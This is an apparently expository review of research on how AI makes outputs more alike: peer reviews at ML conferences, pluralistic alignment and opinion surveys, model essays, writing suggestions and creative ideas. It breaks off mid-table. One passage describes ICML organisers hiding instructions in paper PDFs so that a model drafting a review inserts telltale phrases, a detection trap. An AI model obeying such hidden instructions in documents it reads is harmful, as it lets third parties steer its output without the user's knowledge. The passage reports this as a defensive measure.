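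These checks support a link between AI use and repetition, but they don't explain most of the jump in 2027. Overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If every pair had risen by that much, overall overlap would have risen by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev associates the remaining 5.6 points with flagged reviews but doesn't claim that AI caused them. Some reviewers whose reviews weren't flagged may have taken ideas from a model and written them up themselves, which no detector of AI prose would catch. The measured increase in AI-written reviews also depends on the detector. MELD flagged 44.6% of ICLR reviews in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027, while a stricter program, GigaCheck, flagged 16.5% and 16.8%.

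Factors other than AI may have contributed. The 2026 form asked reviewers for "weaknesses" and the 2027 form asked for "critical weaknesses", which could steer reviewers towards the same main faults, although they did not list fewer problems. The number of papers in the sample also doubled. If many of the additional papers were hasty work with obvious faults, reviewers would have repeated each other more with or without AI. Neither explanation accounts for the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper. The measurement also has a weakness, because language models extracted the problems and matched them, but only the extraction was checked against human labels.

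Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a smaller effect across all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. Another detector had classed about 21% of these reviews as fully AI-generated. They compared reviews of different papers using a whole-text similarity score, which doesn't separate wording from substance. On this score, where 1 means identical, fully AI-generated reviews averaged 0.486 and the rest 0.467.

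The contrast was much stronger when Baumann and colleagues generated reviews of 60 papers themselves with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. No phrase of that length appeared in more than 0.8% of the real AI-generated reviews. Every AI reviewer in the experiment got the same instructions, so the results probably exaggerate how similar AI reviews are when thousands of people prompt the models in their own way. They are a better guide to what would happen if a conference ran one official AI reviewer.

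In the 60-paper experiment, GPT's and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. Two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.14, and AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human ones. This suggests that the models share a standard, or a bias, that human reviewers don't. If the models measured the same thing as people, just with less noise, the correlation between AI and human scores should be about √(0.14 × 0.49), or 0.26. Sixty papers are too few to be confident in that conclusion, and GPT's scores on their own did have a correlation of 0.26 with human ones.

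### What happens when a conference allows AI

Conferences have not settled on a policy for AI reviewing. NeurIPS 2025 banned AI from the core tasks of reviewing, while ICLR 2026 let reviewers use it to write reviews. AAAI 2026 supplied AI reviews alongside the human ones for all 22,977 main-track submissions. Survey respondents there preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues. EMNLP 2026 showed AI reviews only to authors, after they had replied to the human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey of ICLR 2025 reviewers in which 56% did not support official AI reviews.

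ICML 2026 applied two policies on reviewers' use of language models at once, and randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one or the other. The conservative policy banned language models entirely. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues compared 1,686 papers that the organisers had randomly moved to the conservative policy with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive one.

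| | Conservative | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Permission made reviews about 7% longer and changed almost nothing else. In a second comparison, reviewers of the same papers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to different policies also gave practically identical scores.

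Many reviewers ignored the rules, so the trial did not compare reviewing with AI to reviewing without it. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a use that it forbade. The organisers had hidden instructions in the PDFs that made a model insert two telltale phrases into its output. This caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban and led to the rejection of 497 papers by the offending reviewers. Pangram, another detector, classed an estimated 59% of reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the conservative policy and 37% for those under the permissive one. (Detectors often mistake polished human reviews for AI-generated ones, so the true shares are uncertain.)

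A gap of 22 percentage points is still large enough to detect a large effect on scores. If AI help raised a reviewer's score by half a point, papers under the permissive policy should have scored about 0.11 higher on average, but they scored only 0.01 higher. There was also no sign that permission made reviewers' scores more correlated. Greater correlation would normally spread the papers' average scores further apart, for the same reason that averaging helps less when forecasters are correlated, but the spread was slightly smaller under the permissive policy.

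However, the trial doesn't show whether reviewers listed the same faults. Two reviewers could give the scores they would have given anyway and still both add faults suggested by a model. The policy forbade that, but over a third of the surveyed reviewers under it admitted breaking it in some way. ICML's critique overlap rose in the year of the trial, but the review form also changed, and public records don't show which policy each reviewer was under. Someone with access to the assignments could run a much better test than any so far by measuring critique overlap in the two randomised groups.

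### The case for consistent reviewers

Authors have good reason to want less variation between reviewers, since a doctoral student's paper may be rejected when different reviewers would have accepted it. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI can make review more systematic and consistent, with people still making the final judgments. In its experiments, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed papers in several roles, such as a theorist who looks for formal rigour and an empiricist who cares about experiments. Another AI agent checked the reviewers' claims, read a simulated author reply and recommended a decision. On 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, its recommendation to accept or reject matched the official decision 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

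The comparison favors the human reviewers, because the official decisions drew on their scores. But matching official decisions is a modest achievement for anyone when a second committee might reverse half of the acceptances. The system needed all its roles to reach 81.8%, including one that rejected nearly everything and one that accepted nearly everything. The theorist alone reached 71.9%, and a combination of the three best roles reached 74.8%. As with Hedden and Raghavan's shared average, the system's consistent output depended on variety among its roles.

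Bad methods can also produce consistency. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if they both chose papers by counting references. They add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time. An unusual paper that one human panel rejects can go to another conference, where the reviewers have different prejudices. If every conference relied on similar models, the paper would face the same prejudices again.

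Human scores are a poor standard to defend, though. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the scores of papers accepted in 2014 and their citation counts seven years later. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. Judged by citations, which are a rough measure of value, the reviewers could therefore recognise weak work but not rank good work. An editor who wants fairer verdicts can reasonably try to make scoring less variable, as long as the change doesn't reduce the number of faults that reviewers find. That reduction would be hard to avoid if a single AI reviewer supplied both the score and the criticisms.

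### AI reviewers that learn from AI reviews

Conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, and developers use published reviews to train AI reviewers. As more of those reviews come from models, the next generation will learn partly from the last. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested the effect on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They trained it on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023.
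2. The resulting AI reviewer wrote reviews of papers from 2024.
3. They trained four successors on 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% came from that AI reviewer and the rest were official.
4. Each successor reviewed the same 2,000 papers, which none of them had seen in training.

| | Official reviews only | AI reviews only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers rated 6, just above the acceptance threshold | 33.4% | 40.0% |
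| Share of papers rated 3, a clear rejection | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| Average difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across different papers | 0.609 | 0.579 |

Reviews of the same paper became about 11% more alike, and reviews of different papers became about 5% less spread out. Harsh ratings became rarer as soon as AI reviews were added to the training data. When a third of the training reviews came from AI, the share of papers rated 3 had already fallen to 8.9%. In one example, the successor trained on official reviews criticised a video-generation paper for leaving out a comparison with a rival method and for not discussing its limitations. The successor trained on AI reviews complained that the results were "not convincing enough" and repeated itself.

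The differences in wording and content are small, and they come from one small model and a similarity measure that can't distinguish a new fault from new wording. AI reviewers trained on past reviews can also be very repetitive. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) scored the variety among three reviews of the same paper at 0.01 to 0.02 for such models, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.31 for its own system of several cooperating AI agents.

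Ho and colleagues then trained another generation. Models whose earlier generations had trained on AI reviews became more uniform than others when they trained on AI reviews again. When they trained only on official reviews, they were about as varied as models without that history, so a supply of human reviews seems to reverse most of the damage. But official reviews are whatever a conference's reviewers submit, and by MELD's count, a model had written or edited nearly two thirds of those for ICLR 2027.

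## Cultural, moral and political questions on which people differ

An editor can try to count the faults that a panel of similar reviewers overlooks, but on many cultural, moral and political questions, people can disagree without either side having overlooked anything. For example, two people can disagree about whether adult children should house a parent who can no longer live alone, even when they agree about the parent's health, the spare room and the price of a care home. Developers have to decide how an AI system should respond when both people ask it.

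### Three ways to answer one question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. (In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a view that the user asks for. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some population gives it.

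Suppose a national survey finds that 55% of people think children should always take the parent in, 30% think they should if they have the room and the money, and 15% think they have no such duty.

| Aim | What users receive | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Everyone gets all three views, with reasons | Does the reply include every reasonable view? |
| Steerable | A user who puts family duty first gets advice based on it | Does the reply follow from the stated view? |
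| Distributional | Of 100 users, about 55 get only the first view, 30 only the second and 15 only the third | Do the shares match the survey? |

Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict, and here a model can't achieve both. A model that always lists all three views doesn't match the survey, in which each person gave only one. If it does match the survey, it gives each user one view and leaves out the other two. Someone who asked such a model the question in five separate conversations would have only a 42% chance of seeing all three.

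Steerable pluralism applies once the user has stated a view, so a model can combine it with either of the other kinds of pluralism. But a son who starts by saying that he puts his own independence first will get help with choosing a care home, and may never read the case for taking his father in. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues warn in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that steerable models could worsen polarisation and create echo chambers.

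Distributional pluralism is useful to a researcher testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying real ones, but it is a poor way to give advice, because what a user hears depends on a random draw. Someone with a decision to make is better served by seeing the range of views or getting help applying their own. Yet researchers have studied Overton pluralism least. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) classified 29 studies by their aim and by whose views served as the standard. Of the resulting 38 entries, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. Surveys probably explain much of the imbalance, since they already provide the shares of opinion for a model to match, whereas somebody has to decide which views belong in an Overton answer.

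### Models and survey respondents

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability that a model gave each answer with the share of Americans who chose it, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. Their score for each question, which they then averaged, was

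alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of options, and W (the Wasserstein distance) is the average number of steps along the scale between the model's answers and the public's, when the two sets are paired as closely as possible. If everyone surveyed picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and one that always picks the fourth scores 0.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as a member of a specific group, most moved only slightly closer to that group.

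This score treats a model as if it were a population. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, a model with a firm answer scores 0.5, as would any single person who had one, while a model that answered at random would score a perfect 1. The closest match to all five political groups, from very conservative to very liberal, was ada, a small and weak base model. It was the one model that didn't generally improve when told which group to imitate, so it probably scored well because its answers were spread across the options rather than because it reproduced Americans' views. A low score shows that a model isn't distributionally pluralistic, but its opinions may still be ordinary. The groups a model matches best and worst are more informative. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people, and all nine models tested matched people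 over 65 poorly.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries, using 2,556 questions from two international surveys and one model from Anthropic. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of people in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose it. When the questions were in Russian, the model's answers stayed closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans, and came no closer to those of Russians.

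Sorensen and colleagues compared the survey answers of base and post-trained versions of several models with people's answers to the same surveys. They used a distance that is zero when each answer has the same share in both sets. The base version of Google's Gemma 7B was at a distance of 0.36 from Americans, and the post-trained version was at 0.52. The reported distance between Japan and the United States is 0.26, so both versions were further from Americans than the Japanese are. All these models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest.

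### Imitation and caricature

Telling the Anthropic model to answer as a Russian changed its answers, sometimes far too much. On sex between unmarried adults, the model mostly gave a single traditional answer, although Russians are divided. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said it was "morally unacceptable", and 42.1% of Russians said it was "morally acceptable". The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when it answered as a Russian. In that role, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%.

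Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether such imitations resemble a group's own members or outsiders' ideas of them. Of 3,200 participants, some answered open questions as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, run in the summer of 2023, answered as each of 16 identities. Wang and colleagues compared the texts on six measures, which for four models gives 24 comparisons per identity for each question. The table shows how many of these comparisons found the model significantly closer to the outsiders, for the three identities with the worst results on the question about their own lives.

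| Identity | What life is like for them (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

Answering as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might perceive immigration differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". But blind people have opinions about immigration policy like everyone else. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" mostly appears in text about blind people rather than by them. White Americans also rarely mention their own race, which would explain the first row.

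The imitations were also less varied than the members' own answers, by nearly every measure. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints that others ignored their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", though one real participant used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its answers incoherent without making them as varied as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a distinctive name such as Darnell Pierre brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, with some exceptions, but using names helped less for White identities.

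Earlier researchers had reported that models reproduce many results of studies on people. Wang and colleagues answer that this earlier work mostly compared averages, while theirs looked at individual answers in people's own words. They accept using models to imitate people in some cases, such as trying out a study before running it or sparing people distressing material. A designer who only wants a wide range of reactions to a product can give the model invented biographies or even star signs, which produced as much variety as race or gender did.

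For steerable pluralism, this suggests that users should name a value instead of a group. A model told "I believe children owe their parents a home" has something definite to reason from, while a model told "Answer as an Indian daughter" is left to guess what she values. Its guess may reflect the ideas of people who have never met an Indian daughter.

### When training favours one side

A model can follow a user's values only if it can identify the choices they imply, and training can damage that ability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options. Each option expressed one end of a cultural dimension, such as collectivism versus individualism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each end of the six dimensions, then tested the copies on new questions,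 including some about work and family, topics left out of the training.

The test had three parts:

1. In the default condition, the model chose an option without any hint about values.
2. In the steering condition, the prompt described one side's principle and told the model to follow it. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow both sides.
3. In the recognition condition, the model only had to pick out the option that matched a described principle.

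After a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all the new questions, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. Steerability started high and then declined. Where it failed, the model gave the trained side's answer whichever side it was told to follow. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In most of them, the model also failed the recognition test, so it could no longer identify which option the other side would choose.

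The damage was reversible. Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama copies, whose steerability and recognition were both near zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions. Both abilities rose above 90%, and the default preference mostly remained. This doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability, because the two kinds of prompt have similar wording and practice on one may help with the other. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models are trained on a mix of goals. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later, and some that could no longer pick the opposing option could still argue for it.

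The experiment shows that a model's default is little guide to what else it can do. A default can be harmless if users can override it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. Likewise, a user who puts family duty first could accept an assistant that favours care homes by default, provided that it changes its advice when she tells it her values. A test whose prompts never mention the user's values can't distinguish that assistant from one that would favour care homes whatever she told it.

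### Essays that make the same case

When people disagree, they mostly argue, and surveys and two-option questions leave this out. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in *Boston Review*. They gave the same questions to five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families. They used another model to extract the arguments and judge which ones substantially overlapped. An argument counted as unique if no other in the same group and debate matched it.

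| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments where the main argument was the same, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays that took a strong stance on a two-sided question, *New York Times* | 76.1% | 63.4% |

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models replied that people should maintain the hygiene that prevents disease but stop neurotically pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote that advertising sustains the obsession, that Americans should wash their hands more, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

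Two features of the comparison exaggerate the gap. An editor invited the nine human writers, presumably choosing people who would say different things, and nine people picked at random might well have repeated one another. Kim, Chang and colleagues also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument before comparing models, which discards any variety within a model. They acknowledge, too, that a unique argument isn't necessarily a good one; the essay on purification, for example, hardly answers the question. Still, these points would have to explain a difference between 65% and 3%, and the gap among supporting arguments doesn't depend on that reduction.

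Asking models for variety helps a good deal. When a model wrote a whole set of contrasting essays in one go, the share of unique arguments ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, the latter above the human figure. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. The five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of those made by several people and 67.8% of those made by only one. Many of the models' additional arguments matched nothing in the human essays, but the debates averaged only about five writers each, so this is weak evidence that nobody holds such views.

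Automatic graders may strengthen the tendency. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested six, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays with shared arguments over essays with unique ones, even when people had written both.

### Suggestions that change what people write and label

Even when people write their own essays, a model's suggestions as they type can make the essays more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants in each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing a key.

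Indian and American pieces on the same subject had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes that would reveal the country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers in each country with unassisted writers in the other to find out which group had moved. Suggestions moved the Indians 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans, and the Americans 0.12 towards the Indians. Part of the difference may be due to the Indians' heavier use of suggestions, since the model supplied 53% of the text in their pieces and 42% in the Americans'. But the Indians moved nearly twice as far with only about a quarter more text from the model,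 so the model's own tendencies probably matter too. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

One Indian participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. A participant with suggestions called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a description that fits Thanksgiving equally well. An essay on biryani written without suggestions explained the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and the pickle and date chutney that go with it, while one written with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

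There is much less evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 assisted Indians named sushi as their favourite food and none of the 24 unassisted ones did, but chance alone would put all three in the assisted group about one time in five. The share who chose Christmas hardly changed. The tests also overstate how certain the similarity results are, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them. But Indians who take paid studies on an English-language website may know American culture better than most Indians do, so the effect on others could be larger.

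AI suggestions could do more lasting damage when people are labelling data, because any disagreement lost from the labels would also be missing from a model trained on them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) tested the effect of suggestions on the labelling of 30 ambiguous clips from surveillance-style video. Eighteen annotators marked when events began and ended, what they were, and whether they were normal or abnormal. Each annotator labelled five clips from scratch and five with labels already proposed by an AI system.

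| | From scratch | With AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per clip | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spread of the marked end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal and abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

This appears to be what a dataset builder would want. The annotators agreed more closely on when a scuffle ended, where differences are mostly noise, but their labels for it remained almost as varied. They accepted only 24% of the proposals unchanged, relabelled half, and reversed the normal or abnormal label on 32%.

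But the entropy figures can't rule out that the proposals swayed people. Entropy measures how evenly labels are spread, so it is the same whether 70% of labels are "normal" and 30% "abnormal" or the reverse. A proposal could turn a minority view into the majority without changing the figure. Gutiérrez and colleagues also computed agreement over blocks of 25 seconds. Moving a boundary by a second or two would seldom affect such long blocks, so some of the extra agreement may be about what happened in the clip. They say their study is too small to rule out subtle influence.

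### Whose views count, and which ones?

A developer who wants a model to reflect people's views has to choose which people. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population is for an assistant with users in every country. Even within one country, a model can match the overall totals and still be seriously wrong about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of something and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly. If the question is whether to house a parent, the model would misjudge both traditional families and other families.

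Dividing survey respondents into smaller groups, the apparent remedy, soon leaves too few people in each group for a reliable estimate. A random sample of 1,000 gives a national share to within about 3 percentage points. If 40 of those people are widowed and under 60, the figure for that group could easily be off by 15 points, and a model that reproduces it is partly reproducing sampling error. Overton pluralism is less affected because it requires only a judgment about whether a view has enough support to include. Which views qualify still depends on the place. In some countries many people would say that the duty to house parents falls on the eldest son, and an answer written for the Netherlands would probably leave that out.

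Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Read literally, the second criterion includes popular falsehoods, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. They recognise the danger of false balance, allow developers to impose further restrictions, and suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has. A simpler safeguard is to check the evidence first and consider popular support only on questions the evidence leaves open.

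Most real questions have factual and moral parts that need to be separated. Research can address whether old people live longer with their children than in a care home, so every user should get the same account of the findings, including any doubts about them. Whether a daughter owes her father a home, even if taking him in would end her marriage, is a moral question that research can't settle. An answer that treats the research findings as a matter of opinion creates false balance, and one that presents a moral view as a finding creates false certainty.

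Most people in a country may hold a harmful view. Durmus and colleagues used a survey question on whether men make better business executives than women. Suppose 60% of people in a country say yes. A journalist who asks what people there think should get that figure, because hiding it would misinform her and make the prejudice harder to fight. But a model should never offer the prejudice as advice to a manager who asks which of two candidates to promote. Distributional pluralism alone would supply it in 60% of conversations, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers first.

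People in that country may object that a company in California is deciding which of their opinions are reasonable. They have a point, but no method avoids the problem, because choosing to filter nothing is also a decision. The objection is weaker if the company publishes its limits and applies them only to advice, not to reports of public opinion.

### The case for one considered answer

All three forms of pluralism start from views that people already hold. Someone who asks for advice may reasonably want help with thinking instead. The fact that 55% of the country would take the father in is not a reason to do so. A sensible friend would ask whether he wants to move, who would be at home during the day and how his last long visit went, and would then say what she thought and why. On this view, a model should work out the best-supported answer it can and show its reasoning, so that the user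 can check it for weak steps. Users who get a list of opinions with no verdict have to do all the reasoning themselves, and a model that reproduces public opinion can't correct it where it is wrong.

Santurkar and colleagues partly agree with this argument. They present their comparison with surveys as a way to find out whom a model fails to represent, and warn developers not to treat it as a target.

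A single verdict is worrying mainly because so many people would hear it. A friend's bad advice affects one family, but a popular assistant's could push a great many people in the same direction. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their own views towards the model's. The cautious middle position that the five models took on cleanliness may be right, but it does not show that they considered the question carefully, because a model can reach that position by conceding a little to each side without weighing anything.

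A conditional answer avoids much of this. An assistant could say that the case for taking the father in is strong if he wants to come and the household could manage for years. It could add that if his son would be acting only from guilt, a good home nearby with frequent visits may be kinder to both. Users can all receive this same text and still decide differently, because the choice depends on facts and feelings that only they know.

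It works less well for people who reject the conditions. Someone who believes that a child's duty to a parent doesn't depend on what the household can manage will find the whole answer slanted, however fair it looks to the system's developers. The answer has to present that view in its own terms, as a duty, rather than as one more preference to weigh.

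## When everyone gets the same idea, advice or decision

Some advice stops being good when too many people receive it. If an assistant recommends the same quiet beach to ten thousand people, the beach will no longer be quiet, even though each person asked a reasonable question and got a reasonable answer. No single conversation would reveal the problem. Sound advice about housing a parent, by contrast, stays sound however many families receive it. Decisions can also do harm when they are all the same. An applicant rejected by one employer can try another, but if both employers screen applications with the same program, the second application may have no chance from the start.

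### The second idea is the same too

Jiang and colleagues studied how models handle real open-ended requests, using 26,070 that they filtered from a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than half asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. To test for repetition, they gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper describes in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

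In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. These scores exaggerate the sameness, because any two answers to one request share a topic, and other researchers found that many genuinely different answers also score above 0.8. But some answers also shared exact wording. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though they share a developer.

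The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. If each model produced distinct ideas, those answers would tend to come from a single model.

Parikh's census counts identical words instead of using similarity scores. The least restrictive of its 96 prompts was "Pick a word." The models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time, and the next most common answer, "apple", got about 5%. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 words that any model gave, so the models weren't just choosing common words. When each model gets one vote per category, the models' answers are about as varied as 2.2 equally popular answers would be, compared with 8.9 for people.

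Asking for something other than the most common answer doesn't help much. Mustard made up 91% of the answers when models were asked for a condiment other than ketchup, Tesla 95% for an inventor other than Edison, and mango 77% for a fruit other than apple. Asking for something unusual has a similar result. In an earlier round, 44 models asked for an unusual fruit named durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. That is more variety than the plain request for a fruit produced, but cooks who ask for an unusual fruit to surprise their guests will still probably end up serving the same ones.

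### What happens to people's work

A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser is the best-known evidence that AI help makes stories better but more alike. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the least creative writers gained most, and the writers seem to have stayed close to the model's ideas.

*Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese and found the same pattern, with AI-assisted work 9–11% more alike than the control group's. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes another study in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had less distinct ideas than people who used a different creativity tool. Both groups had help, so help alone can't explain the difference.

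In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement over whether AI helps or harms creativity comes from confusing the novelty of a single work with the diversity of a population of works. The distinction mattered in one test of 22 models and 102 people, where the models' ideas were individually more original than the people's but also more alike.

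Azad and Baten's formula predicts that the loss of diversity grows as more people use the same assistant. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds this pattern when everyone who adopts AI works with the same agent. Collective diversity declines as adoption spreads, but an early adopter would notice only that quality rises and the work takes less effort.

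How people use the assistant also matters. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two preregistered randomised trials in which people could use AI for creative writing. Some earned rewards for quality alone and others for being original compared with their peers. Those rewarded for originality produced a more diverse body of writing as a group, and they still used the AI but copied less of its text word for word. So at least part of the narrowing comes from writers having no reason to look past the first decent suggestion.

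It is harder to say whether AI narrows the topics scientists study. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cites an analysis of 67.9 million papers from 1980 to 2024 as another case in which individuals gain but the range of their collective work narrows. Most of that period came before chatbots, and the analysis covers AI methods of every kind. These methods tend to need large datasets, so researchers who adopt them may crowd into subjects where data already exist, even if no model suggests a topic to them.

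More recent evidence comes from over 400,000 papers in the Web of Science database. Since ChatGPT's release, authors have published more, and their papers have become more alike in content and style. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years. AI may also affect style and content differently. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts of various kinds, in which language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The difference matters because a field suffers much less if everyone writes the same introduction than if everyone tests the same hypothesis.

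### Will people get tired of it?

Cultures have survived earlier pressures towards sameness. *AI与人* (Liu, 2026), written for a Chinese newspaper, summarises a *Nature* feature of 1 September 2026 in which the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi compares AI with globalisation. Some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, have fallen, but new small-scale cultures keep appearing. The article adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when they worry that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Many already avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

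Jo and Raghavan's trials give this argument some support, since writers who had a reason to differ did so while still using the tool. But the correction depends on people noticing the sameness. Readers recognise overused phrases because they see them everywhere, whereas someone who asks for a boat name sees one name and can't tell how many other boats have it. Someone who wants to stand out may also ask the same model for something unusual and get the same answer as others who asked for that.

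People may also react by changing only their vocabulary, which would make their prose more varied but leave their opinions similar. People who write with an opinionated model can come to share its views, and in an experiment that Liu describes, surveys still found the effect a few weeks later. A writer who removes the model's telltale phrases from an essay may therefore still hold the view it suggested.

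Variety will probably return where people can see the sameness and gain by being different, as in fashion, fiction and advertising. It seems less likely to return in holiday plans or summaries of historical events, where most people are content with a good answer.

### Fewer facts than a web search

Summaries of events are close to what Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured. This research, led from the University of Copenhagen, tested 27 systems on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop:

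1. Each system answered 200 differently worded requests about each topic, such as a request for an essay on it.
2. A language model split the answers into about 70 million individual claims.
3. Software grouped claims that meant the same thing.
4. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each topic, after adjusting the samples so that a larger one would not look more varied just because of its size.

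The effective number is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If a system makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, D is about 1.2, because someone reading the answers would hear almost nothing but the first. For comparison, Wright and colleagues applied the same procedure to as many as 40 of the top Google results for each topic.

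| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
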